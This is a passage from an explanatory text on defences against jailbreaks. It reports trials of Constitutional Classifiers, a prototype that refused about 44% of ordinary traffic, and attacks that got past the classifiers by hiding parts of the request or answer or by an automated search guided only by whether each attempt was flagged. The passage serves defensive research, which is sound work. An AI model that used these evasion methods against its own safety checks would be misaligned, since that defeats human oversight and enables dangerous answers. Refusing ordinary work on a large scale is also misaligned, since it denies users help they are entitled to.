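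The defense was meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. In a first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. No participant reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

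A practical version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than Claude did without it, and added 23.7% to the computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. This evaluation was also static, although it included techniques absent from the training data. People who could adapt their attacks did better, and Anthropic reports that one participant or team in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced a universal jailbreak.

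Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the same design further and found more successful attacks. The attackers hid parts of the request or the answer, so that a classifier reading only one side of the conversation missed them. But two of these disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

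The remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. A check that needs less computation now screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the latest version, this check is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes. The table counts a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

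| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Those that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the last system above the third, although Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The last system clearly needs less computation, using 3.5% as much as the separate classifiers.

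Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describe a fully automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). They report that it produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only information about whether each attempt was flagged. The attack triggers many flags, so they recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many attempts instead of judging each one alone.

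### Where each result stops holding

Training on noise or weather perturbations is no longer enough once someone benefits from the model's errors. A spam filter trained on accidental misspellings may work well until spammers start choosing misspellings to evade it. Even without an attacker, the acceptable error rate depends on how often people use the model and how much harm each error does. If the accepted error rate is 1%, a network that classifies ten million noisy images a day could make 100,000 mistakes daily.

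Smoothing protects only against perturbations shorter than the certified radius, and an attacker who changes every pixel slightly soon exceeds it. The software also has to draw new noise for each image, because an attacker who learns reused noise can search for a perturbation that fools the network on most of the noisy copies. Augmentation used within adversarial training improves robustness to the perturbations that training searches over, but gives no assurance about others.

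According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response works only if the developer detects a new jailbreak early and retrains quickly, and each failure in the meantime does little harm. It is not enough when a single answer can cause a disaster, because it blocks a jailbreak only after someone has used it. Detection is easier if many well-meaning people look for jailbreaks and report them, or if attackers try out a method on trivial requests before using it for dangerous ones.

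The case for Constitutional Classifiers also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which their most successful participant has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to any one question. If building a weapon takes ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed help with all of them is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, compared with 60% if it takes only one.
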